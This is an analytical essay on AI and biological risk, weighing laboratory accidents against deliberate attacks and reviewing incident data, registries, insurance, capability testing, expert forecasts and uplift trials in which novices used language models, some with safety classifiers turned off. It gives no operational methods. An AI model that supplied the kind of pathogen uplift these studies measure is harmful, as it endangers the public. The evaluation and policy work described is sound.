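*expected number of accidents = amount of work × accidents per unit of work.*

In 2024 Canada had 71 exposure incidents across about 1,050 active laboratory licences, or 67.5 for every 1,000 licences. If the number of licences tripled and the rate stayed the same, Canada could expect about 213 incidents a year. To keep incidents at 71 a year, laboratories would have to cut the rate by two-thirds, to 22.5 per 1,000 licences. The number of licences is a crude measure of how much work laboratories do, because one laboratory may do far more experiments than another, but better measures of the rate are hard to obtain.

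The total can grow faster still if newcomers have more accidents than established laboratories. The figures below are invented to show how.

| Laboratories | Experiments | Accidents per 1,000 experiments | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, before growth | 10,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Newcomers, before growth | 500 | 20 | 10 |
| Established, after growth | 20,000 | 3 | 60 |
| Newcomers, after growth | 5,000 | 12 | 60 |

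Newcomers and experienced workers each cut their accident rate by 40%, but the total number of accidents still doubles after the growth, from 60 to 120. Newcomers then do a fifth of the work and have half the accidents. To keep the total at 60, both groups would have to cut their rates by 70% instead of 40%.

AI might help laboratories expand their work without having more accidents. In the worldwide survey, 69.3% of incidents were associated with procedural mistakes, and an AI assistant might notice a missing step before the experiment began. Needles and other sharp objects accounted for 27.2% of the occurrence types that Nafees and colleagues recorded in Canada, and a robot can't be infected by the needles it handles. Commercial aviation has grown enormously while its fatal accidents have become rarer.

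Automation also creates failures of its own. For example, when a machine jams, somebody may have to open it and reach inside. CNAS (2024) warned that automated laboratories could suffer the problems that have long troubled other complex automated systems, and that competition might lead companies and countries to put speed ahead of safety.

Advice from an AI model may also prevent fewer accidents than one would expect. Most of the infected people whom El Jaouhari and colleagues described were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens. They probably knew the correct procedure already, so a reminder would have helped only if they were about to forget a step. But nine cases are too few to settle the matter, and experienced people may have been infected more often because they handle pathogens more often. Nobody yet has good evidence on whether AI raises or lowers the accident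 rate, so GovAI's argument is strongest as a warning that a falling rate would not be enough by itself.

### Whether AI is increasing the amount of dangerous work

Several developments in 2026 suggest that AI is making biological experiments faster and easier to request. In August, a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). An interviewee in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* said that more companies now offer biological design through a web page or a software connection, so customers no longer have to install and run a specialised model.

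Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and then direct the instruments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes how the agents improved a method of making DNA and stored a digital message in DNA. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, interpreted some results and dealt with a few equipment failures. Turner thinks such systems could widen access to both useful and risky work, because the person requesting an experiment no longer needs to know how to do it.

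AI might instead reduce the number of experiments by letting scientists answer some questions on a computer. But a design that looks promising on a computer may not work in a living cell, so scientists still have to make and test it. If a model can produce a thousand promising designs in an afternoon, a laboratory may test more designs than it did when each took months of work.

These examples are much better evidence that AI speeds up biology than that it increases work with dangerous pathogens. AutoDNA's demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals, and most proteins that AI helps to design could not infect anyone. A tenfold increase in harmless experiments would hardly affect the number of serious accidents. GovAI's multiplication should therefore use the amount of work with organisms that can cause disease, and no published figure seems to show how much AI has increased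 this work.

### Laboratories outside the usual rules

GovAI uses "grey zone" for people who work with dangerous materials outside or at the margins of normal safety and security procedures, and whose aims are harmless or unclear. They include hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and new companies that don't know what precautions they need. Such places exist even without AI. For example, a company in Reedley, California, stored human pathogens without proper precautions.

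*A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that many experts consider the risk of escapes low where governments enforce good rules, especially if laboratories follow strict safety practices. If they are right, a shift of work towards places with weak rules would raise the average accident rate. Robert Kadlec, a biodefence specialist, worries about the spread of high-containment laboratories and about secretive research with links to governments. According to an annotated bibliography from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, he wants officials to treat both as a security problem, but one of the remedies he considers urgent is stronger biosafety standards.

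AI companies have already had users whose purposes they could not easily establish. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that might support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens report that in two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function experiments on dangerous viruses. These cases were misuse if the researchers were planning a weapon, but if they were studying how pandemics start, the main danger was an accident, and a refusal might also have reduced that danger.

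Those two cases fit only part of GovAI's description, because Anthropic linked the wider pattern of research to governments, which are rarely short of money. Some trends also work against decentralisation. NTI notes that companies are building closed biological datasets, which could concentrate the most powerful capabilities in a few wealthy organisations. AI might then spread routine biology to thousands of small laboratories while the most hazardous work stayed in large ones. That would add many minor accidents but leave the risk of a severe one mostly unchanged.

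### A registry of accidents and near misses

GovAI proposes a central registry of accidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology, with a common set of categories. It would build on existing systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program, but cover more laboratories and record what part AI played.

Suppose a model writes a protocol that omits the step for killing a virus before staff take it from a sealed cabinet. A technician notices and adds the step. Because no one was harmed, the laboratory may not report the mistake, and each laboratory that gets the same protocol has to catch it for itself. A human adviser's mistake usually affects a few colleagues, but a popular model could repeat its mistake in hundreds of laboratories in a week. If several laboratories reported the mistake to a registry, the developer could correct the model and warn the others.

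The categories matter because existing systems count different things. The American figures are counts of reports, while Canada's studies count incidents or the people involved. Canada also collects reports of events that exposed no one, and Balbontin and colleagues confirmed 355 of these. AI regulators have the same difficulty. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites an OECD finding that rules and databases differ on whether a near miss counts as an AI incident.

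Other industries already learn from near misses. International aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, and banking rules treat them as useful data for managing risk. Building a laboratory registry on the Select Agent Program would make a no-blame approach harder, because that programme can punish laboratories. Hobbyists would have even less reason than biosafety officers to trust a regulator. NIH's proposed confidential data centre is one possible solution.

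Automated laboratories could also keep records that do not depend on anyone's honesty. Chan and colleagues recommend that these laboratories log their activity, report incidents and require human approval for safety-critical steps. They also recommend that scientists assess biosafety before and during each project. A log could show exactly what the model recommended and whether anyone changed it, details that a tired technician might misremember.

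### Checks by insurers, funders and investors

GovAI also wants insurers, grant-makers and investors to consider a laboratory's biosafety before they commit money. Two further priorities are to require proof of good biosafety from users of the riskiest AI models and to set containment standards for self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and machines carry them out.

NIH already sets safety conditions on its grants, but investors and insurers could influence private companies without public funding. An investor could ask who is responsible for safety and whether the building suits the planned work. An insurer could charge a careless laboratory more or decline to cover it. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* argues that liability and insurance influence behaviour well before an accident, because people take more care when they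 expect to pay for the damage.

It is often unclear who should pay for an accident. One company may supply the AI model, another may supply the DNA, and a third may run the experiment. The developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project, and the laboratory controls the work, but none of them sees the whole project. An infection may also cross borders, and courts in several countries may then disagree over which should hear the case.

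Insurance also protects poorly against the worst accidents. A small company that started a pandemic would go bankrupt after paying a tiny fraction of the cost, so it has little financial reason to worry about the rest. Its insurer would have capped the payout. Insurers also need records of past losses to set a sensible price, and a registry could eventually provide some. Garage hobbyists may have no insurer, grant or investor, so this proposal would miss some of the people GovAI is most concerned about.

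New requirements could also delay useful research. Harvard's Belfer Center lists faster drug discovery, better mRNA design and personalised medicine among the benefits of AI in biology, and looks for ways to reduce catastrophic risk without slowing legitimate work. A large drug company could afford a safety certificate, but a start-up with three employees might not. If the start-up responded by avoiding grants and insurance, officials would know less about it than before. GovAI replies that shared standards could support the growth of AI-assisted biology and reduce the pressure to cut corners to keep up with competitors. That is more plausible if the standards depend on the organism, so that a company working with harmless yeast has almost no paperwork.

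### Testing for severe harm, whatever the intent

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) suggest another way to limit the burden. They treat accidents and misuse together, and choose what to test based on how much harm could follow. Rules on dual-use research had done this for years.

The proposal concerns AI models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences. Developers and governments would identify which AI capabilities could help with each kind of experiment that American policy already singled out as dangerous. They would decide which test results would require safeguards, then test for those capabilities before releasing a model. The tests would not depend on a list of known pathogens, because a list cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet.

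Testing an AI model can itself cause accidents. To find out whether a model can design a more dangerous virus, a scientist might have to build the virus it designs. Pannu and colleagues mention American efforts to develop "peaceful proxy" tests, which would measure the same ability with less hazardous material. They found no published third-party assessment of the biosecurity risks of models trained on biological sequences or structures. Bettelheim and Owens report that in 2026 a group of researchers complained that developers often released new biological models without even basic safety assessments.

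Pannu and colleagues would test first for capabilities that could lead to pandemics in people or similar outbreaks in animals or plants. They want regulators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax" so that most research can continue unhindered. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where several of them work, likewise warns of "high-consequence accidents or misuse". It prioritizes AI that could make it much easier to recreate extinct viruses, or create new pathogens, capable of starting a pandemic.

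This approach would close part of the gap in California's law, because testing would not depend on whether anyone meant to make a weapon. But it would leave out most of the accidents in the Canadian records. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that traditional biosafety gives more attention to common, less serious risks than they do. If a technician caught salmonella after following a chatbot's advice, the infection would belong in GovAI's registry, but Pannu and colleagues would not make preventing it a priority in their tests.

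## Whether the largest pandemics would start with attackers or with accidents

Pannu and colleagues propose testing AI models for severe harm whatever its cause, so they don't need to decide whether attackers or accidents are more dangerous. But anyone who defends the emphasis on misuse as a response to relative risk has to assume that somebody will both want to start a pandemic and succeed, and that accidents will seldom be as bad. The historical evidence on both points is thin, and some of it supports the opposite view.

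### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass deaths. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) called it the only group that had yet tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale. It also had far more money than most terrorists. GovAI estimates that the group had between $500 million and $2 billion, adjusted for inflation, and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction.

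The cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its biological attacks. For the report *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a team led by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig interviewed former members, some of them on death row. The cult made a series of errors with anthrax and botulinum toxin, and one member nearly drowned after falling into a vat of the toxin, according to CNAS (2011). The group kept trying to get a weapon of mass destruction and had more success with sarin, which killed 20 people in two attacks.

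People on both sides of the argument can cite Aum, which shows that a rich, determined group may want to kill indiscriminately, but also that money and determination may not be enough to succeed. Neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin spreads from person to person, though, so even a fully successful attack with either would not have started a pandemic. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult a key data point because there are so few cases, which is also a reason not to draw strong conclusions from it.

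Aum wanted to cause mass deaths with germs but lacked the expertise and material to do it. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters of 2001, their sender had both. The letters killed five people. The sender could probably have killed more but seems not to have wanted to, since two of the letters told the reader to take penicillin.

Luca Righetti of GovAI has estimated how often a lone attacker or a group of up to five might have both the desire and the ability to carry out a biological attack. He thinks about 89,000 people worldwide could make a dangerous virus and get past the practical obstacles, but hardly any of them would try. Even among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, he estimates that only about 0.3 per million would try in a given year. His numbers imply roughly one capable attempt a century, with about a one-in-five chance of starting an epidemic that kills more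 than 10,000 people. The resulting annual chance of such an epidemic is 0.15%, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

Nearly all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that the motive to start a pandemic is exceptionally rare. Many terrorists want attention more than the highest possible death toll, and a contagious disease would kill their supporters too. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. But a person acting alone has fewer allies to protect, and members of a doomsday cult might not care. Several interviewees thought an attempt was plausible about once in a generation.

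### Whether missing skill was the barrier

Snyder-Beattie thinks attacks have been rare and weak mostly because the technology was too difficult. He also thinks many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and that AI could make the means widely available. If he is right, attackers' failures in the 1990s are weak evidence about the risk in the 2030s.

There is good evidence that AI can supply some of the missing knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the study in which novices with a model were about four times as accurate, concludes that people with limited training can now perform at or above expert level, and that a general-purpose model can now lower the natural barrier that expertise poses to hazardous experiments. Righetti considers a future model that lets an extra 10% of science graduates make an influenza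 virus and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that the number of capable people would rise to about 981,000 and the annual chance of an epidemic to 1.0%. Part of that increase comes from his assumption that people without doctorates would also become twice as likely to try. The experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower figures, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

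Those tasks took place on a computer, though, whereas Aum's mistakes happened in a laboratory. In the randomised trial, the organisers gave 153 novices all the materials and eight weeks to work. Only 5.2% of those with language models finished the three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with just the internet, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. That is about four people against five, too few to detect a modest effect in either direction. The models dated from mid-2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI had not removed the barrier by then, but weak evidence about late 2026.

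Organisation and persistence matter as well as skill. A good AI adviser might have spotted some of Aum's technical errors, but it could not have stopped the cult's members from falling into the vats. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers willing to spend a month on a virus, only about 8% would still be working on it after a year. To help the many who would otherwise give up, a model would therefore have to make the work much quicker, not just explain it. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who also described biological weapons as hard to make, and as poor weapons in any case. Olvera concluded that AI might do little to change this in the near term.

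The argument about missing skill shows that future attacks could be worse than past ones. Whether a capable attacker is likely to appear soon also depends on how many people would try if attacks became easier, and nobody has good evidence on that.

### Whether an accident could kill millions

In 1977 an influenza strain that had circulated in the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world. Influenza viruses normally change a great deal in twenty years, but this one had hardly changed, so scientists suspected that it had been stored frozen. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, by Williams, Lewis and colleagues, lists a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial as the two leading explanations. Nobody has settled which is right. A vaccine trial is not laboratory work, so the pandemic may not have been a laboratory accident, but under either explanation people caused it unintentionally.

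*Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics* puts the death toll at 700,000. No known biological attack has killed nearly as many people. The deadliest, Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War, killed at least tens of thousands. Still, 700,000 deaths is well short of many millions. Older people had some immunity from earlier exposure to the strain, so the toll was probably lower than it would have been for a virus new to everyone.

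Other escapes of contagious diseases ended quickly. In 1978 Janet Parker caught smallpox at Birmingham Medical School in England, where she worked, and became the last person known to have died of it. How the virus reached her is still uncertain. A SARS outbreak that began in a laboratory in 2004 stopped at nine cases. Health officials had a vaccine against smallpox, and people with SARS mostly pass it on after they are visibly ill, which makes them easier to isolate. Officials would have neither advantage at first if a fast-spreading influenza virus leaked from a laboratory.

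Research on enhanced pathogens raises the possible toll of an accident, because some of these experiments give a virus the traits it would need to spread among people. Snyder-Beattie accepts this but thinks the damage would not greatly exceed that of a natural pandemic. He argues that scientists doing such work are trying to imitate what nature might produce and are not combining as many harmful traits as they can. His one clear exception is mirror bacteria.

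Even if he is right, natural pandemics can be terrible, as the 1918 influenza was when it killed tens of millions of people. An accident that bad would easily pass even Anthropic's COVID-19 threshold. Snyder-Beattie has a much larger disaster in mind, one that kills a substantial fraction of humanity. Accidents are a plausible cause of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, but a much less plausible cause of the end of civilisation. People who disagree about whether accidents could be catastrophic therefore often disagree about how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

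Estimates of how likely such an accident is vary widely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites an estimate by Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that an accidental release has about a 0.5% chance of causing a bird flu pandemic each year, or 10% by 2043. *Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics* uses a simple model based on the number of past accidental pandemics and assumes that risky research grows by 2.5% a year. For the ten years from 2024, the model gives a 56% chance of at least one more accidental pandemic if it counts only the 1977 influenza as a past case, and 76% if it also counts COVID-19.

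The model's author considers those figures too high. The same method, applied from 1977 onwards, would have given a more than 90% chance of at least two accidental pandemics by now, and laboratories have become safer since 1977. Specialists also disagree about the method. Righetti notes that Klotz and Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch bird flu experiments, reached vastly different conclusions about laboratory accidents from similar models.

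### Accidents inside weapons programmes

The 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk was an accident in a Soviet weapons programme, so it does not fit neatly on either side of this comparison. A fault in the air handling at a military plant let the anthrax escape. Williams, Lewis and colleagues count at least 68 deaths, though others give 66. The toll stayed in the dozens largely because anthrax does not pass between people. The same government also worked on genetically engineered smallpox, which would have spread from person to person.

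Snyder-Beattie takes this possibility seriously in his own estimates. He leaves aside AI systems that might act on their own, and divides the risk of a catastrophe that kills a substantial fraction of humanity as follows:

| Source | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning scientists | About 5% | 1–10% |
| State weapons programmes | About 15% | 5–25% |
| Terrorists and other non-state attackers | About 80% | 65–95% |

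He attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidental or unauthorised release. He thinks a government would be about as unlikely to use such a weapon on purpose as to start a nuclear war, whereas weapons programmes have had many accidents. By his figures, these releases make up at least 12% of the total risk, more than twice the share from well-meaning scientists. An unauthorised release could be an insider's deliberate act, so not all of this risk is accidental.

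He warns readers not to take the numbers literally and says they rest largely on "vibes and heuristics". He also gives the best argument against his low estimate for deliberate use by states, which is that a government might release such a weapon during a nuclear war, when survivors would be least able to cope with it.

*What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release* (2020), a post on the blog *Reflective Disequilibrium*, is about the same danger. Defence and weapons research on dangerous pathogens has often infected workers, and some agents have escaped. Simply extrapolating those accident rates suggests that a large illegal programme working on agents capable of a global catastrophe would release one within a few decades. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since staff who knew what they were handling would have strong reasons to be careful. But secrecy would make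 accidents harder to prevent, because a hidden programme cannot invite outside inspectors or share the lessons of its mistakes. Terrorists have accidents too, and if the vat at Aum's laboratory had held a contagious virus, the cult could have started an outbreak before it planned to.

Accidental leaks from secret weapons laboratories are hard to classify. They are accidents, so they weaken the claim that nearly all of the worst outcomes would be deliberate. But the safeguards that might prevent them are closer to those for misuse, because ordinary biosafety rules do not reach a secret weapons laboratory, while a chatbot's refusal to help its staff might slow them down. Such refusals are a small obstacle for a government, though a larger one for a group like Aum. California's SB 53 would arguably cover a leak from a weapons laboratory, because the stock there is a weapon, but not a leak from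 a vaccine company.

### What forecasters were asked

Most expert forecasts combine attacks and accidents, which limits their help with this question. The best known comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the risk of a "human-caused epidemic" with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%.

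The Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study introduces it as research on how language models "might enable bioweapon use", so a reader could easily take 0.3% as the chance of an attack. The memo does not define "human-caused", but the institute's follow-up does. In it, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a "human-caused disease outbreak" was in 2028, counting only outbreaks that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage, and the median answer was again 0.3%. A footnote explains that "human-caused" covers accidental as well as intentional releases. The earlier study probably used the term in the same way. A similar question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* also counts both kinds of release.

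The institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, did separate them. Williams reports the results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* In the table, the first figure is the median for biological risk experts and the second is the median for superforecasters, unless otherwise noted.

| Survey | What people estimated | Releases included | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Number of laboratory escapes killing at least 1,000 people by 2050 | Escapes only | 0.5; 0.68 |
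| 2022 tournament | Number of biological attacks killing more than 1,000 by 2050 | Attacks only | 3.4; 2 |
| 2022 tournament | Number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 by 2050 | Attacks only | 0; about 0.19 |
| 2025 study | Chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028 | Memo does not specify | 0.3% (experts) |
| Follow-up | Chance of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028 | Attacks and accidents | 0.3%, later 0.2% (everyone) |

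For events that kill 1,000 people, the experts expected about seven attacks for every laboratory escape, and the superforecasters about three. This is the most direct support in any of these surveys for the view that attacks matter more. But the tournament had no question about escapes that kill 100,000 people, so it gives no such ratio for pandemics. An attack with anthrax could kill 1,000 people without any chance of killing millions. The superforecasters also thought states were about four times as likely as terrorists to carry out an attack that killed 100,000 people, whereas Snyder-Beattie attributes most of the risk to terrorists. The superforecasters made these forecasts before ChatGPT came out and might answer differently now.

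Experts in the 2025 study thought the annual chance would rise from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Those measures would do little to prevent a spill in an established laboratory, so the experts evidently expected most of the added risk to come from people the measures could stop, who are mainly attackers but include reckless amateurs. Accidents could still account for most of the original 0.3%.

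All these figures warrant caution. According to *We don't know how concerned experts are*, only 3% of the roughly 1,500 experts the institute invited to the 2025 study completed it, perhaps because the invitation warned that it would take 5 to 15 hours. People already worried about the subject may have been the most likely to finish. The 2022 tournament had only 14 biological risk experts, eight of whom were graduate students.

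The experts' conditional forecasts have not held up well either. In the 2025 study they said the risk would be 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments, which most expected only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached that level within months of the survey. Yet the median forecast among the 77 people in the institute's follow-up was still 0.3%. Half of the answers lay between 0.005% and 1%, a two-hundredfold spread. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning how little the models had helped the novices in the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their forecast and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

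Older forecasts of attacks also proved inaccurate. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) cites several prominent people who predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. No biological attack on that scale has happened.

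### Which comparisons the evidence supports

The historical record suggests that accidents are more likely than attacks to start a pandemic. No known attack with a disease has killed 100,000 people, while the 1977 influenza probably began with a mistake and killed several times that number, and COVID-19 may have begun with one. This comparison rests on only one or two disputed events, so it would be rash to project it forward, but it does rule out the claim that accidents cannot cause pandemics.

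No known attack or accident has caused a disaster much worse than COVID-19, so judging which is more likely to cause one depends on reasoning about what an attacker could choose and repeat. That reasoning suggests attacks are more likely, with mirror bacteria and weapons programmes as the main exceptions. How much more likely depends on how many people would try and how much AI would help them, and both remain uncertain in the forecasts.

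Counting small incidents does not help determine whether the largest pandemics would start with attacks or accidents. Williams, Lewis and colleagues cite historical rates of up to one bioterrorist event a year and 1.73 accidental or deliberate exposures to a pathogen. Most attacks kill nobody and most laboratory infections do not spread, so the answer depends on how unusual the exceptions are.

Subtracting Righetti's 0.15% for lone attackers from the institute's 0.3% for all human causes would not reliably show the risk from accidents and larger groups. His figure covers epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, while the institute's starts at 100,000, and different people made the estimates by different methods. The institute could get a far better answer by asking its next panel to divide the 0.3% into terrorist attacks, state attacks, accidents in ordinary laboratories and accidents in weapons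 programmes.

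## Whether accidental harm from AI can be measured as misuse can

Even if the forecasters split their 0.3% between attacks and accidents, both figures would still be opinions. Researchers studying misuse have firmer evidence, because they can give people an AI model and see what it helps them do. Laboratory infections are too rare for the same kind of experiment. If companies and governments mainly write rules for dangers they can test, this difference alone could lead them to focus on misuse.

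### How an uplift study works

An uplift study resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either an AI model and the internet or the internet alone. Everyone attempts the same task, a safe substitute for part of an attack. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the researchers compare the two groups.

The internet-only group is essential because so much information is already online. In one of the first studies, in 2023, students used chatbots to look into planning a biological attack, but no group did the same with only the internet, so the study could not show what the chatbots added.

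Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the early research. Later studies by RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, did include an internet-only group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Peppin and colleagues objected that samples were small, that companies published few details of their methods, and that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in most of the studies. Their main criticism was that the studies tested only whether people could find information and make plans. Because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps.

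That was a fair description of the evidence in December 2024. Two trials have since put novices in a real laboratory, which answers part of the criticism.

### The two laboratory trials

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran the smaller study, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees who had never done laboratory biology and gave half of them OpenAI's o1 model. The task was a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with the model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, but chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for only three people with the model and two without. A difference of one person is no evidence of an effect, and staff also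 helped people who got stuck.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of 153 novices described earlier, in which few people completed the core tasks and access to language models made no significant difference. Most participants were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resembled making a virus, using harmless materials. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The graders did not know who had used a model.

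The detailed results are more favourable to the models than the main result. People with a model had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55.3% of the internet-only group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

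After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have any effect from modestly reducing the chance of success to greatly increasing it, though probably not fivefold or tenfold.

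The trial was too small because success was rarer than planned for. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the other group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Both trials also left out much of what an attacker must do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of making one product from start to finish. Nobody had to work in secret, pay for equipment or release anything. The trials therefore meet Peppin and colleagues' objection about practical skill but not their request for a study of the whole chain.

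A result for novices using a chatbot may not hold for other users or other software. Chan and colleagues note that a model can do more when connected to software that lets it plan and use other tools.

### Company trials with trained biologists

AI companies also test people who already know biology, usually with written tasks. Anthropic reports these tests in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders counted how many of 18 possible "critical failures" each protocol contained, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

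The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. Every protocol had at least one critical failure. In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than the Opus 4.6 group, although they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. With groups of about 10, small differences in conditions or in the people recruited can outweigh a difference between models.

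Anthropic's next two exercises had a different design. Biologists worked with experts in using AI to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus. Every team had the model, and the exercises compared teams that had a plant disease specialist with teams that had a general microbiologist. Anthropic reports that in the June 2026 exercise, which used Claude Mythos 5 and had six biologists, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The later exercise, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), used Mythos 5.1 and had five biologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

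These exercises suggest that a model can make up for much of a biologist's missing specialist knowledge. But they had no comparison group working unaided, so they can't show how much the model improved anyone's plan. The company's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls below its novel-weapons threshold also depended on experts' ratings of how helpful the model was. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the conclusion but objects that it relies on subjective judgements by possibly fewer than ten experts.

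### Why the same design fails for infections

In principle, researchers could run an uplift study on accidents by giving AI models to some laboratory workers and not to others, then counting the infections in each group. This would be difficult because the study would have to run for a long time.

Suppose that without AI, laboratory workers have 1.0 infection per 1,000 person-years (one person working for one year is a person-year), and that AI raises this to 1.2. Both figures are invented. The researchers want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real increase of this size four times out of five. They also want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if AI makes no difference. The standard approximation for the number of person-years needed in each group is

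*n = 7.84 × (0.0010 + 0.0012) ÷ 0.0002² ≈ 431,000.*

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The bracket adds the two infection rates, because more infections mean more random variation. The 0.0002 is the difference the researchers hope to detect. Because it is squared, halving the difference roughly quadruples the required study size.

At the end, the researchers would expect about 431 infections in one group and 517 in the other. At Canada's rate of about four infected people a year, recording that many would take more than 230 years. Hong and colleagues' trial amounted to about 13 person-years, if a working year is 1,800 hours. Answering the question would take about 65,000 trials of that size.

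The study becomes much easier if the effect is larger or the event is more common, as these invented figures show.

| What researchers count | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Person-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, rising by a fifth | 1 per 1,000 person-years | 1.2 per 1,000 person-years | 431,000 |
| Infections, doubling | 1 per 1,000 person-years | 2 per 1,000 person-years | 23,500 |
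| Near misses, rising by a fifth | 1 per person-year | 1.2 per person-year | 431 |
| Small mistakes, rising by a fifth | 50 per person-year | 60 per person-year | About 9 |

A trial could not detect even a doubling of infections, though a large country with excellent records might eventually detect one. Those records could not easily show whether AI caused the increase, because laboratories are not assigned at random to use it.

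If laboratories that use AI reported 80% of their infections and other laboratories reported 60%, the AI users would appear to have an infection rate a third higher even if the true rates were the same. Such a gap in reporting could easily arise, because laboratories that keep good digital records may be more likely both to adopt AI and to report accidents.

Accident records rarely show how much work people did, so the Canadian rate has to rely on the number of licences. Even a rate per person-year could mislead if AI let each scientist do more experiments in a year.

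Workers in one laboratory share air filters, managers and habits, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty workers in twenty different laboratories. A study would therefore need more people than the formula suggests. A result from a well-run university laboratory also might not apply to a start-up without a biosafety officer.

### What researchers could measure instead

The easiest substitute is to test what AI models know about laboratory safety. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios about laboratory hazards for *LabSafety Bench*. They worry that a model's fluent answers may lead researchers to trust it too much. The best model identified hazards correctly 67.85% of the time, but the models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

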